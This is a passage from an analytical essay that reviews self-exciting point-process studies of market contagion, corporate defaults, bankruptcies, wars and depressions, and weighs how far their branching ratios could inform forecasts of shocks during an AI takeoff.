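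ETAS needs far more data than any record of wars can supply. *EarthquakeNPP* fits a version with nine parameters, including the background rate, to 79,037 earthquakes in its statewide Californian dataset alone. Seismologists can also check thousands of forecasts within a few years, whereas a ten-year forecast of major wars can be checked only once a decade. The comparison with neural networks is a reason not to compensate with a more flexible model, because the flexible models needed the small earthquakes most. Records of politics and finance often omit the equivalent small shocks, and these gaps introduce their own biases.

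Faults also change slowly and don't respond to forecasts. Nobody updated the models' productivity parameters during the eleven years of the Californian experiment, and most of the forecast totals remained reasonable. In contrast, central banks change their rules after a crisis, governments form new alliances after a war, and a credible warning may prevent the event it describes. Some of these responses would reduce the rate of later shocks. ETAS cannot represent this reduction because its kernel is never negative.

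Size may be the hardest part of an aftershock model to transfer to other shocks. Seismologists can estimate an earthquake's magnitude within minutes, and the same scale works for every earthquake in the record. Researchers can measure wars by deaths, financial crises by lost output and supply collapses by missing shipments, but these measures have no standard conversion. Deaths might also be a poor guide to the shocks a war triggers. A blockade of Taiwan with few deaths could damage the chip supply more than a much deadlier war elsewhere. A war's final size is unknown when it begins, and may include the effects of other shocks that the war triggered. A forecaster would therefore have to use something known at the start, such as which countries are fighting and what they export, and estimate separately how strongly it affects each kind of later shock.

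## Contagion in markets and company defaults

Financial shocks resemble the shocks of a takeoff more closely than earthquakes do, because people cause them and react to them. Markets also produce new prices every day, which gives researchers thousands of observations. Large price moves clearly cluster. Between mid-September and mid-November 2008, the US stock market rose or fell by more than 5% on eight days, and it had done so on only sixteen other days since the Second World War.

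### Price jumps across six regions

Aït-Sahalia, Cacho-Diaz and Laeven (2010) reported that count in *Modeling Financial Contagion Using Mutually Exciting Jump Processes* and modelled the bunching with a Hawkes process. In their model, a stock index follows a steady trend, with ordinary daily fluctuations and occasional jumps. A jump can raise the chance of further jumps in the same region and elsewhere, and this effect decays exponentially. They used daily indices for the United States, the United Kingdom, developed Europe and Japan from 1980 to 2008, and for Latin America and emerging Asia from 1988. They fitted the model to the United States and one other region at a time.

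Nobody observes these jumps directly, since a 2% fall might be a small jump or a large ordinary fluctuation. Aït-Sahalia and colleagues therefore used the generalized method of moments. They worked out what the model implies for 21 summary statistics, such as the average daily return, how extreme the largest falls are, and the correlation between one day's return and the next, then chose the 13 parameter values that brought these predictions closest to the data. The correlations provide the information about triggering, because in this model neither ordinary fluctuations nor independent jumps would make one day's return correlate with the next.

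Dividing each estimated increase in the jump rate by the decay rate gives the branching ratios.

| Region paired with the US | US to US | US to region | Region to region | Region to US | US jumps per year | Average US jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.06 | 4.6 | −3.1% |
| Developed Europe | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.06 | 3.9 | −3.3% |
| Japan | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 4.8 | −3.0% |
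| Latin America | 0.74 | 0.23 | 0.76 | 0.12 | 19.8 | −1.6% |
| Emerging Asia | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.17 | 29.5 | −1.4% |

Self-excitation is strong nearly everywhere, and in every pair US jumps affect the other region more than that region's jumps affect the US. The US effect is statistically significant for the United Kingdom, Europe and emerging Asia, while none of the reverse effects is. The published article, *Modeling financial contagion using mutually exciting jump processes* (2015), also reports that the US market typically influences other markets more than they influence it.

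However, we can't conclude that two estimates differ just because one is significant and the other isn't. If we treat their errors as independent, the estimates for the two directions differ by about 2.4 standard errors for the United Kingdom, 1.7 for Europe and less than 1.5 for the other three regions. The asymmetry is therefore well supported for the United Kingdom and plausible for the rest.

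The branching matrix fitted to the United States and the United Kingdom implies that a background jump in the US leads to an average of about 20 jumps across the two markets, counting itself, while one in the UK leads to about 3. These totals are sensitive to small changes in the estimates because the matrix's spectral radius, 0.91, is close to 1. Raising the US self-excitation ratio from 0.84 to 0.89 would roughly double the total for a US jump, and the standard error on that ratio is about 0.3.

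Another weakness, visible in the last two columns of the table, is that what counts as a jump depends on the region paired with the US and the years in the data. As a result, the US market has about 5 jumps a year in one fit and 30 in another. The records for Latin America and emerging Asia begin after the crash of 1987, and in those fits the model treats much smaller falls as jumps.

Trading hours also complicate the comparison, because Tokyo is closed when New York is open and Japanese prices can respond to American news only on the next calendar day. Aït-Sahalia and colleagues therefore shifted the Japanese data by a day. As a check, they also used opening and closing prices for the main American and Japanese indices from 1984. With these prices, the estimated effect of US jumps on Japan rose from 0.19 to 0.52, while Japan's self-excitation fell from 0.81 to 0.49. The effect of Japanese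 jumps on the US stayed near zero in both versions, so the direction of influence is more reliable than its size.

They also read newspaper reports on each day since 1980 when the US market fell by more than 3%. Most of the falls began with American news, such as job figures or interest rates, and then spread abroad. But the sample includes foreign shocks only if they reached the United States, so it can't show how often foreign shocks fail to spread.

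Aït-Sahalia and colleagues say that their model measures contagion without identifying its source. If bad news about the world economy usually reaches American investors first, US prices will fall before others even if no market affects any other. Aït-Sahalia, Laeven and Pelizzon (2014), in *Mutual Excitation in Eurozone Sovereign CDS*, applied the approach to the price of insurance against default by eurozone governments. They concluded that a policy to lower the price for Greece would have been much more effective than a similar policy for Ireland, but this follows only if the estimated links are causal.

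### Do defaults cause other defaults?

Companies default together in recessions, and the recession may be the only reason. To find out, researchers model the default rate of company i as

λ_i = f(X_i, Y, Z, D)

where X_i describes the company's own finances, Y is the observable state of the economy, Z is a hidden factor that affects all companies, and D is the record of other companies' defaults. A model with only X_i and Y assumes that one default doesn't change the odds of another once the state of the economy is known. Schwenkler (2021), in a conference talk on this research, explained that tests in 2007 had rejected this assumption for US companies, and that researchers added the hidden factor in 2009.

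In *Exploring the sources of default clustering*, Azizpour, Giesecke and Schwenkler (2018) found that the hidden factor alone did not fully explain the clustering. They rejected the model without D and found strong evidence that a default directly harms other companies. Once they allowed for all four influences, the remaining clustering was statistically insignificant.

Leaving out either Z or D also makes forecasts worse. In forecasts of the number of US defaults between 1991 and 2012, models without the hidden factor tended to understate the risk, according to Schwenkler, while models without contagion gave too wide a range. The range was probably too wide because a hidden factor has to vary widely to account for all the clustering by itself.

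Other researchers doubt that contagion is needed to explain clustered defaults. *Corporate bond defaults are consistent with conditional independence* repeats the earlier kind of test but estimates default rates only from data available before each forecast, as a bank would have had to. With this and one other change, the test no longer rejects independence. *Intersectorial default contagion* describes a similar result from 2010, which Lando and Nielsen obtained by changing the formula for the default rate. These results weaken the case against the simplest model, but they don't directly test the 2018 model.

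*Modelling clusters of corporate defaults* (2022) challenges the contagion explanation more directly. In its model, the economy switches between hidden regimes, some worse for companies than others, and this significantly reduces the role of contagion. Azizpour and colleagues rejected one kind of hidden factor, but one that changes more abruptly might explain the clustering better. Hawkes's warning about drifting background rates also applies here. Contagion probably exists, since companies lend to and buy from one another, but the estimated share of clustering due to it depends on how freely the rest of the model can vary.

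Some clusters fit neither explanation well. *Clustered Defaults* (Duan, 2009) cites the 24 railway companies that defaulted on a single day, 21 June 1970. Simultaneous defaults like these need a common-shock model.

### Dutch bankruptcies

*Intermittency in firm bankruptcies from register data* (Pijpers and Diemer, 2026) shows how much results can depend on the method. It uses court decisions from 2009 to 2024 in the Dutch bankruptcy register, excluding one-person businesses. Dutch courts declare most bankruptcies on weekly hearing days. Pijpers and Diemer defined a burst as a run of consecutive hearing days on which a given sector had at least one bankruptcy, and studied how long each sector went without a bankruptcy before the next burst.

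They summarized the timing with a number k, the shape parameter of a Weibull distribution. The chance of a new burst is proportional to t^(k−1), where t is the time since the last one ended. If k is 1, the elapsed time makes no difference, as in a Poisson process. If k is below 1, a new burst is most likely soon after the last one ends.

With all sectors pooled, k was 0.70, so a new burst was about half as likely ten weeks after the previous one as it was after one week. Allowing for differences between years barely changed k, but allowing for differences between sectors raised it to 1.09 and removed the apparent clustering. Some sectors have bankruptcies almost every week and others have hardly any, so pooling them produces many short gaps and many long ones even if no bankruptcy affects another.

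Pijpers and Diemer then added links between sectors, using national accounts that record how much each sector buys from every other. For each sector, they calculated the share of its supplies that came from sectors where a burst had just begun, and did the same for its customers. In the full model, which also allowed for differences between sectors and years, k was 0.98. A rise of ten percentage points in the supplier measure was associated with a 21% higher chance of a burst three months later and a 19% higher chance six months later. For customers, the figures were 13% and 8%. These delays are consistent with late payments and missing parts, which drain a company's cash gradually.

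The size of this effect needs checking, though. The paper concludes that sector differences improved the fit most, but in its tests of burst timing, adding the three-month links gave nearly twice as large an improvement, after the one-month links had added little. A downturn that reaches suppliers before their customers would also produce a delayed link without any contagion.

An appendix to the same paper estimates the branching ratio for the country as a whole, and the result looks alarming. It uses monthly bankruptcy counts covering 44 years and rearranges the variance formula for a Hawkes process:

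n = 1 − √(mean / variance)

For counts over two months, this gives a branching ratio of 0.93, or 0.87 to 0.90 after Pijpers and Diemer removed slow economic cycles. The estimates rise with longer counting periods, and extrapolating them gives about 0.99. Taken literally, that figure would mean that only one bankruptcy in a hundred is a background event.

The formula is valid only if the background rate is constant. Imagine a country that averages 1,000 bankruptcies every two months, with no contagion at all, but whose underlying rate varies by 25% because of interest rates and tax deadlines. The variance is then about 63 times the mean, and the formula gives a branching ratio of 0.87. With 10,000 bankruptcies and the same variation, it gives 0.96. The estimate approaches 1 as the counts grow, so a larger country or a longer period would look closer to a runaway chain for no reason to do with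 triggering. (Researchers also dispute whether similar estimates show that stock markets are near 1.)

The two halves of the paper measure different things. Pijpers and Diemer note that grouping bankruptcies into bursts hides some of the clustering, but the analysis of burst timing is still better evidence about contagion because it at least accounts for sector and year. The figure of 0.99 should not go into a forecast.

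### The 2008 and COVID-19 crises compared

A crisis that begins inside the financial system might spread differently from one that begins outside it. Persia (2026), in *Financial Contagion as a Self-Exciting Point Process*, tested this on funds that track eight sectors of the US stock market, such as energy, technology and financial companies. The study covered two periods, from June 2007 to the end of 2010 and from June 2019 to the end of 2023. Persia counted an unusually large daily fall in a sector as a stress event, and larger falls could trigger more events.

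Persia compared four models: a Poisson process with a constant rate, one with a rate that follows a trend, a Hawkes process for all events together, and one with a branching matrix for the sectors. Each model implies how many events to expect between one event and the next. If the model is right, these expected numbers follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. A statistical test can measure how far they depart from it, and a low p-value is evidence against the model.

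| Model | p-value, 2008 crisis | p-value, COVID-19 period |
|---|---|---|
| Poisson, constant rate | below 0.001 | 0.019 |
| Poisson with a trend | below 0.05 | 0.020 |
| Hawkes, all events together | 0.067 | 0.139 |
| Hawkes, with a branching matrix | 0.004 | 0.309 |

Both Poisson models failed in both periods. The simpler Hawkes process fitted the 2008 crisis best, and the version with a branching matrix fitted the COVID-19 period best.

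The spectral radius of the matrix was 0.84 for the 2008 crisis and 0.58 for the COVID-19 period. In 2008, each stress event in financial companies directly triggered an average of 0.81 more events in the same sector, compared with 0.17 in the COVID-19 period. Counting only chains within that sector, clusters averaged 5.3 events in 2008 and 1.2 in the later period. Persia attributes the difference to banks' mortgage losses and funding problems in 2008, and to rapid support from governments and central banks in 2020.

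This explanation is reasonable, but the estimates support it less strongly than they appear to. The 2008 matrix comes from the version of the model that failed the test for that period. Persia also estimated 80 parameters from 159 events: the matrix's 64 entries plus the background and decay rates. To make this possible, the fitting method pulls the entries towards zero and penalizes matrices that are close to instability, so a spectral radius below 1 is partly a result of the method. Persia notes that the estimates have no uncertainty bands and that assuming a constant background rate may exaggerate the triggering.

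Some details are also hard to reconcile with the story. The strongest link between different sectors in 2008 ran from technology to energy (0.36), while financial companies had little effect on any other sector. In the COVID-19 period, self-excitation was highest in consumer goods and services that people can postpone buying (0.56). Persia attributes this to lockdowns and changes in household spending, but that sector's first recorded stress event was in February 2021, a year after the crash. Much of the "COVID-19" pattern may therefore reflect the inflation and rising interest rates of 2022.

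### From days to years

A branching ratio of 0.8 or 0.9 from these studies is hard to apply to wars, financial crises and supply collapses, first because the events are of different kinds. In a forecast for a takeoff, the whole financial crisis of 2008 is one shock that includes the eight days of 5% moves.

In their newspaper survey, Aït-Sahalia and colleagues found 63 days on which the US market fell by more than 3%, and they combined falls less than six weeks apart into 23 groups. If each group were a cluster, the mean cluster size would be 2.7 and the branching ratio 0.63. A list of crises would contain at most 23 events and would omit all the triggering within the groups. The daily falls don't show whether one crisis raises the odds of another several years later.

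These methods can also barely detect triggering that takes years. The stock market study used correlations over just three days. Most of the raw correlation between days disappears within five, yet the fitted model for the United States and the United Kingdom implies that the extra risk after a US jump takes about four months to halve, because triggered jumps trigger others, and even that figure is an extrapolation. The estimates would be no different if a depression helped bring a warlike government to power and a war followed six years later.

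The branching ratio depends on the mechanism, so a forecaster who stretches the kernel from weeks to years to model slower shocks has no basis for keeping the same ratio. A fall in prices can force investors who have borrowed money to sell at once, which lowers prices further, and this can repeat many times in a week. Wars have no slower version of this process. A branching ratio of 0.84 for US jumps therefore gives no reason to think that a war triggers 0.84 further wars, or a credit crisis 0.84 further credit crises.

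Longer periods also make it harder to tell triggering from changes in the background rate. The state of the economy usually changes little from one day to the next, so a burst of falls within a week is at least some evidence that one fall led to another. Over a decade, alliances, debt levels and technology all change at about the same speed as the effects the forecaster is trying to measure. The Dutch estimate of 0.99 shows how large the resulting error can be, even with hundreds of months of data.

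The market studies are more useful for describing what happens within a single financial shock. If a war started during a takeoff, prices could fall in several regions within days, which would affect AI companies that depend on outside funding. A company that planned to raise money in London if New York became difficult might be unable to raise it in either city. A forecaster could use daily data to model how quickly funding would become unavailable, but would have to use the much shorter list of past wars and crises to estimate the chance that a war sets off a credit crisis.

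## Whether wars, depressions and financial crises cluster

Earthquakes and daily stock market falls cluster strongly, but they would not hold up AI development for years, as wars and depressions would. The record of wars and depressions is much shorter, and it is harder to interpret because researchers have to decide what counts as one war or one depression before they can test whether one leads to another.

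### Ninety-five wars

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist, made the early case that wars break out independently of one another. In *The Distribution of Wars in Time* (1944), he counted 299 outbreaks of war in 432 years, or 0.69 a year, and found that they resembled a Poisson process. He compared them with factory accidents and deaths from horse kicks, which follow roughly the same distribution.

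*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) repeated the test with modern methods on the 95 interstate wars that began from 1823 to 2003 and caused at least 1,000 battle deaths. A new war began every 1.91 years on average. Clauset fitted a model in which the chance of a new war is the same every year, then used it to generate artificial records. About 13% of these differed from the model at least as much as the real record did (p = 0.13), so he could not reject the model.

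A p-value of 0.13 doesn't establish that wars are independent. It is not the probability that the model is true, and a model in which wars sometimes trigger others might fit just as well. Clauset acknowledges that a sample of 95 wars gives any test limited power. The model also passed only narrowly, since in 2009 he had recommended a cut-off of 0.1 for tests of this kind.

The longest gap between wars, 18 years from 1828 to 1846, fits the model badly. At the fitted chance of 42.8% a year, fewer than 1% of records this long would contain such a gap. Clauset's test compares the overall shapes of two distributions, so a single extreme value hardly affects it. The most likely explanation for the gap is a lower background rate rather than triggering, because there were far fewer states in the 1830s than now.

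Wars don't seem to set off many separate wars within months. Clauset fitted the model only to gaps of at least a year, but his figures imply that in 17 of the 94 gaps, the next war began in the same calendar year. A Poisson process with the same average would produce about 21 such cases. If each war triggered 0.2 others on average, all within the same year, there would be about 33. Triggering over five or ten years would be much harder to detect in this record.

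Large wars look more clustered. Clauset defined these as the deadliest quarter of wars, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths. Ten began between 1914 and 1939, or one every 2.7 years, but five began between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years. To test whether chance could explain this, he simulated histories that kept the real starting dates but gave each war a size drawn at random from the historical sizes. About 11% of these histories contained a period as violent as 1914 to 1939, and 62% contained a peace as long as the one after 1940. He estimates that the current pattern would have to last about another century before it was clear that the underlying risk had fallen.

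The simulation keeps the real dates on which wars began, so it includes any clustering in those dates. Given those dates, it tests whether large wars tend to occur near other large wars. It does not test whether wars trigger other wars. Taken at face value, Clauset's model implies a war as deadly as the Second World War about every 161 years, or a 6% chance per decade.

### Contagion within regions and between pairs of states

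Clauset calls it a mystery that the rate has stayed so steady while the number of states, their populations and their weapons have changed so much. One explanation he considers is that Europe became more peaceful after 1945 while wars became more common in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia, so the changes cancelled out.

A worldwide count can hide triggering in the same way. Suppose a quarter of all wars happen in a region where the branching ratio is 0.5, and the rest are independent. The long-run variance-to-mean ratio is 4 in that region but only 1.75 worldwide. Europe may have been such a region. *Diffusion of War* (Faber, Houweling and Siccama, 1984) found that between 1816 and 1980 war spread like an epidemic in Europe but not in the Americas, Asia, the Middle East or Africa. Outbreaks in one region were unrelated to outbreaks elsewhere. If that still holds, it is mildly reassuring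 about the risk of a war over Taiwan spreading to other regions, though today's great powers have commitments in several regions.

*The Epidemiology of War, 1816-1980* (Houweling and Siccama, 1985) used a method from epidemiology to test whether wars close together in time are also close together in space more often than expected by chance, and found significant evidence that they are. This is better evidence of contagion than clustering in time alone, because neither a decade when war was more likely worldwide nor a region that was always war-prone would produce it. However, a region that became war-prone for a decade would produce the same pattern, even if none of its wars caused another.

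Davis, Duncan and Siverson (1978), in *The Dynamics of Warfare*, counted pairs of opposing states instead of wars, splitting multilateral wars such as the Second World War into separate pairs. Their data covered 1816 to 1965. They distinguished addiction, in which a war changes the odds that its own participants will fight again, from infection, in which war spreads to others. They found positive infection and concluded that it lasts for a moderate time. A model in which each gap between outbreaks depends on the previous four gaps accounted for the effect.

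Much of the disagreement with Clauset probably comes from whether one counts pairs of opposing states or whole wars. If an alliance of four states goes to war with an alliance of three, there are up to twelve pairs of opponents but only one war. A count of pairs would record a burst of outbreaks where a list of wars records a single large event. Clauset's list records the Second World War as one war with 16.6 million battle deaths.

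A model of shocks can count a war that spreads as one shock or as several, provided the forecaster doesn't mix the two conventions. If a war over Taiwan that draws in Japan counts as one shock, its spread to Japan belongs in the distribution of war sizes. If Japan's entry counts as a second shock, the spread belongs in the branching matrix. Taking war sizes from the first convention and the branching ratio from the second would count the spread twice.

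Evidence on addiction is also mixed. In *The War-Weariness Hypothesis*, Levy and Morgan (1986) studied great-power wars from 1500 to 1975 and found no sign that a war made its participants less likely to fight again. The gaps between wars were consistent with an exponential distribution, as in a Poisson process. This counts against a negative kernel for wars, at least among great powers. The seriousness of the first war also made no difference to the chance of a second, so the study gives little support to an aftershock model in which bigger wars trigger more wars.

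In *Testing the Power-Law Hypothesis of the Inter-Conflict Interval*, Okamoto, Yoshimoto and colleagues (2023) measured 2,369 gaps from the end of one conflict to the start of the next for the same pair of states. The data cover 1816 to 2014 and include threats and displays of force, and most of the conflicts were not wars. Gaps of between about 250 days and 55 years followed a power law with an exponent of about 1.3.

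That curve implies that, among pairs that clash again within 55 years, the rate of new conflict falls from about 0.43 per year after one year of peace to 0.08 per year after ten. The rates apply only to these pairs because a pair that never fights again contributes no gap between conflicts.

The fall in risk could also come from pooling different pairs, as it did with Dutch bankruptcies. Suppose half the gaps come from pairs that clash at a steady rate of 1 a year, and half from pairs that clash at a steady 0.1 a year. The pooled rate would fall from 0.55 a year to 0.11 after five years of peace, because nearly all the gaps that last that long belong to the calmer pairs. Okamoto and colleagues found that successive gaps for a pair were uncorrelated, as their model predicts, but this would also be true if each pair had its own steady rate.

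The finding is a reason for people planning for a takeoff to treat a recent clash in the Taiwan Strait as a warning that another may follow. It doesn't show that the first clash itself makes a second more likely, and it gives no information about wars between other states.

### Growth within a war

A small war can also become a large one without adding an entry to a list of wars. In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) compared yearly estimates of battle deaths in 299 civil wars and 22 interstate or colonial wars between 1946 and 2008. In civil wars, the estimate was the same as the previous year's in 44% of cases, partly because the data often spread a war's total evenly over its years. When the estimate did change, it was about as likely to rise as to fall.

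Each additional year of war carried about a 10% risk that the death rate would roughly double and a 1% risk that it would rise tenfold or more. If these risks are independent from year to year, a war that lasts three more years has about a 27% chance of at least one such doubling. Very large civil wars tended to de-escalate, but large wars between states showed no such tendency.

They then tried to reproduce the historical sizes of wars between states. A model that combined only starting size and duration produced too few large wars, while models with escalation came much closer. There is less evidence for these wars than for civil wars. Only 18 lasted long enough to provide yearly changes, 97 in all, so the researchers used the pattern of escalation from civil wars. To get the best match, they multiplied the starting sizes by 20 and let the fighting change twice a year.

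This work does not address whether one war sets off another, because Clauset and colleagues deliberately left out relationships between conflicts. Its main implication for a model of shocks is that a forecaster would have to keep revising the estimate of a war's size and, with it, the odds of a financial crisis. A war over a blockade, for example, might begin with few deaths and become a hundred times deadlier.

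Researchers have fitted Hawkes processes to political violence, but on a much shorter timescale. *Bayesian spatiotemporal modelling of political violence and conflict events* (2024) applies a daily-count version to events such as attacks. The model's branching ratio describes how violent events trigger others within a conflict, not how many further wars one war triggers.

### Depressions as chains of disasters

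*Disaster Begets Crisis* (Nowotny, 2011) models depressions as a Hawkes process with effects that last for years. Nowotny wanted to explain why stocks have historically returned so much more than government debt. Earlier economists had suggested that investors demand compensation for the risk of rare economic disasters, but they treated each disaster as an isolated event. Nowotny pointed out that the American economy shrank by more than 10% a year from 1930 to 1932, which would be very unlikely if each year's fall were independent of the others.

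In his model, a country's disaster rate λ follows

dλ = κ(λ̄ − λ) dt + Y dN

Here λ̄ is the background rate, 0.045 a year, and dN is 1 when a disaster happens and 0 otherwise. Each disaster raises the rate by Y = 0.20 a year, and the excess then decays at a speed of κ = 0.368 per year. This is the exponential Hawkes process in different notation.

The branching ratio is Y/κ, or 0.54. Nowotny's long-run mean rate of 0.1006 a year implies a ratio of 1 − 0.045/0.1006, or 0.55, and the difference is probably due to rounding in the published parameters. At a ratio of 0.55, the mean cluster contains 1/(1 − 0.55), or about 2.2 disasters. The direct effect of each disaster halves in ln 2/0.368, or 1.9 years. If we count the further disasters it triggers, the expected increase in the disaster rate takes about four years to halve.

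After a long calm, one disaster raises the annual rate of disasters from 4.5% to 24.5%. The chance of a disaster in the next year rises from 4% to 19%, and in the next five years from 20% to 49%.

Nowotny chose the parameters to match 57 crises in 20 OECD countries, from a dataset by the economists Robert Barro and José Ursúa. In each crisis, the economy contracted by more than 10%.

| Total fall in consumption | Chance per year (model / record) | Average length in years (model / record) | Average fall (model / record) | Disasters per crisis (model) |
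|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% | 3.1% / 3.8% | 4.3 / 5.3 | 24% / 24% | 3.1 |
| More than 15% | 2.1% / 2.2% | 5.1 / 5.6 | 29% / 32% | 3.8 |
| More than 25% | 1.0% / 1.1% | 7.2 / 6.2 | 40% / 45% | 5.5 |

The model matches the frequency of crises well, but its smaller crises are too short and its largest ones too long. It does less well with financial markets. In the simulations, 41% of stock market falls of at least 25% coincide with an economic contraction of at least 10%, compared with 28% in the historical record. The model would need more than six disasters in quick succession to explain how expensive insurance against market falls became in November 2008, but Nowotny counts only one.

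The branching ratio of 0.55 is easy to misuse, as the last column of the table shows. By the model's parameters, an average disaster reduces consumption by about 8%, so it usually takes several to make one serious depression. A forecaster of AI progress would count the Great Depression as one shock, but in Nowotny's model it would be a cluster of disasters. Most triggered disasters make the same depression longer and deeper, and the branching ratio between separate depressions could be zero. A forecaster who used historical depressions as the background shocks and then added a branching ratio of 0.55 would count the same losses twice.

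Nowotny also picked values that reproduced the frequency, length and depth of crises, rather than estimating the ratio from the dates of disasters, so the ratio comes with no estimate of its uncertainty. Even the comparison of lengths is loose, because a crisis in the model ends when the disaster rate has fallen halfway back to its long-run mean, which may not be when output stops falling.

A drifting background rate of disasters could also explain long depressions. Nowotny's general model lets this rate vary for reasons unrelated to past disasters, as in earlier work by Jessica Wachter, but he switched this feature off to isolate the effect of triggering. The calibration therefore shows that triggering is sufficient to produce realistic depressions, but not that it is necessary. An economy that takes four years to hit bottom after one bad shock would produce similar data.

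The rates are per country. The 57 crises are far from independent, because the world wars and the Great Depression each struck many of the 20 countries together. For modelling a takeoff, the lengths of the crises may be more useful than the branching ratio. A five-year depression would cover half of a ten-year takeoff, so a war could easily overlap with it by chance.

### From one kind of shock to another

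Stock market crashes and depressions often coincide, but many crashes pass without a depression. Nowotny, using Barro and Ursúa's data, reports that when stock markets in OECD countries fell by more than 25%, 28% of the falls came with an economic contraction of more than 10%, and 11% came with one of more than 25%. Barro and Ursúa's paper, *Stock-Market Crashes and Depressions*, gives figures of about 20% and 3% outside wartime. A large share of the worst cases therefore happened during wars, which may have caused both the crash and the depression.

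Some of this overlap is coincidence. If a crisis begins in 3.8% of years and lasts 5.3 years, a country spends between a sixth and a fifth of its time in one. A randomly chosen year would then fall within a crisis nearly as often as a peacetime crash coincides with one. A peacetime base rate would be lower and make the comparison fairer, but 28% still overstates how much a crash adds to the risk. Markets also fall because investors expect a depression, so a crash that comes before one may not have caused it.

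The order of events is clearer within finance. Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff found that banking crises often precede or accompany government debt crises and help to predict them. At least part of this link is probably causal, because governments rescue banks with borrowed money and lose tax revenue when lending stops. Reinhart and Graciela Kaminsky found that banking trouble typically comes before a currency crash, which then makes the banking crisis worse. In 1931, Austria's largest bank failed in May, Germany had a banking crisis in July, and Britain left the gold standard in September. In a model of takeoff, though, a banking crisis and the currency crash that follows it within months would usually count as one financial shock.

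The link from war to economic trouble has the most support. Dario Caldara and Matteo Iacoviello built an index of geopolitical risk from newspaper articles. Investment, employment and stock prices tend to be lower after the index rises, and economic disasters are more likely when it is high. Because the index rises with threats as well as fighting, these results can't be used to work out the number of financial crises per war. In *The Price of War*, Jonathan Federle and colleagues found that output falls by about 30% in a country where a major war is fought. Nearby countries also lose output, but distant ones are much less affected.

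Distance from the fighting protects a country less when the war closes a bottleneck in world trade. After war broke out in the Middle East in October 1973, Arab oil exporters cut supplies, the price of oil roughly quadrupled within months, and much of the industrial world went into recession. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 is a more recent case. The Falklands War of 1982, which is also on Clauset's list, hardly disturbed the world economy. Averaging over such different wars would give a poor estimate of the economic effects of a war that stopped chip exports from Taiwan, because no war in the record from 1823 to 2003 involved an essential product whose production was so concentrated in one place.

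The evidence that economic trouble leads to war, rather than the reverse, consists mainly of famous cases. The Great Depression helped bring the Nazis to power, but the Second World War began in Europe ten years after the 1929 crash, so a similar effect might arrive only after a takeoff had ended. A supply collapse can lead to war faster. Japan attacked the United States in December 1941, a few months after losing access to American oil, but the embargo was a response to Japanese expansion, so the war and the loss of oil shared a cause.

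The table sets this evidence out in the form of the earlier branching matrix, with the triggering shock at the top of each column.

| Shock that follows | After a war | After a financial crisis | After a supply collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | Conflicting tests: little sign of triggering worldwide, some contagion in Europe and between pairs of states | Individual cases, such as the 1930s | Individual cases, such as Japan in 1941 |
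| Financial crisis | Measured links from war and geopolitical risk to economic losses, but no count of crises per war | Measured links from banking crises to debt and currency crises, mostly within one episode | Individual cases, such as the recession after 1973 |
| Supply collapse | Individual cases with a clear mechanism, such as the oil shock of 1973 | Individual cases, such as the collapse of trade in 2008 and 2009 | Individual cases, such as the spread of food export bans in 2007 and 2008 |

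Three of the nine cells have statistical evidence, but none of it gives a branching ratio that a forecaster could copy into the matrix. In the other six, the cases show that a link is possible but not how often it occurs, because people remember the wars and shortages that led to something worse. To estimate a ratio from cases, a researcher would need a list of all supply collapses, including those that led to nothing, and a rule for how long after a collapse a war still counts as its consequence.

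A small value is the most reasonable starting point for the effect of wars on other wars if the forecaster counts each multilateral war as one shock. The value for the effect of wars on supply collapses should depend on where the war is, because a single average would be too high for most wars and far too low for one in the Taiwan Strait.

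## Estimating triggering from few events

A list of past wars or crises gives their dates but rarely shows which shock triggered which. Researchers have to infer the branching ratio from the dates, usually by maximum likelihood, which finds the parameter values that make the observed dates most probable.

### Maximum likelihood

For N shocks at times t_1 to t_N in a record that lasts T years, the logarithm of the likelihood is

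log L = Σ log λ(t_i) − ∫ λ(t) dt from 0 to T

The sum is high when the model's shock rate is high at the times shocks happened. The integral is the model's expected number of shocks over the whole record, so subtracting it penalizes a rate that stays high while nothing happens. Adding triggering improves the fit only if shocks tend to follow soon after other shocks.

The earlier example, with shocks after 2, 3 and 3.5 years, shows how little we can learn from a short record. Suppose the record lasts ten years and contains no other shocks. With the original parameters (a background rate of 0.1, α = 0.5 and β = 1), log L is −6.72. For a Poisson process with a rate of 0.3 a year it is −6.61, which is slightly better, even though all three shocks fell within eighteen months. The best-fitting exponential Hawkes process has a branching ratio of about 0.3 and a log L of −6.47. The dates are only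 16% more probable under this process than under the Poisson process, and it has two extra parameters.

Worrall and colleagues describe expectation–maximization, which alternates between estimating the probability that each shock triggered each later one and updating the parameters to fit those probabilities. Bayesian fitting combines the likelihood with a prior and gives a distribution for the branching ratio. *Approximation of bayesian Hawkes process models with Inlabru* (2022) represents this distribution with 10,000 samples.

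To check the fit, researchers rescale time. They replace each date t_i with the number of shocks that the fitted model expected up to then:

τ_i = ∫ λ(t) dt from 0 to t_i

This clock runs faster when the rate is higher. As in Persia's test, the gaps on it should follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. In the three-shock example, the rescaled gaps under the original parameters are 0.20, 0.42 and 0.32. All are well below 1. But a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest distance between two distributions, still wouldn't reject the model at the 5% level, because it can reject hardly any model with so few gaps.

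### A few dozen shocks

In *Effective Measure of Endogeneity for the Autoregressive Conditional Duration Point Processes*, Filimonov, Wheatley and Sornette (2013) tested maximum likelihood estimation on simulated Hawkes processes. They generated 100 records for each branching ratio and fitted the model to 3,000 events from each record. For true ratios below 0.9, the error was at most 0.1 in about 90% of cases. The average error was very small in records longer than about 200 to 400 events, except when the true ratio was near 0 or 1. Estimates were too high near 0 because a ratio cannot be negative, and too low near 1 because the effects of an event outlasted the record.

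Lists of major wars and depressions are far shorter. If the error shrinks with the square root of the number of events, an error of 0.1 in the branching ratio with 3,000 events becomes 1.0 with 30, which covers everything from no triggering to a runaway chain. This extrapolation is crude, but the range would be wide even if historians knew for certain which shocks had been triggered by earlier ones. If 15 of the 30 had been, the best estimate would be 0.5, with a 95% interval from 0.28 to 0.82, so the mean cluster could contain from 1.4 to more than five shocks. The estimate is even less certain when researchers have only the dates.

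For weak triggering, the length of the record matters more than the number of shocks. If the true ratio is near zero and the decay rate β is known, the standard error of the estimate is approximately

√(2 / (βT))

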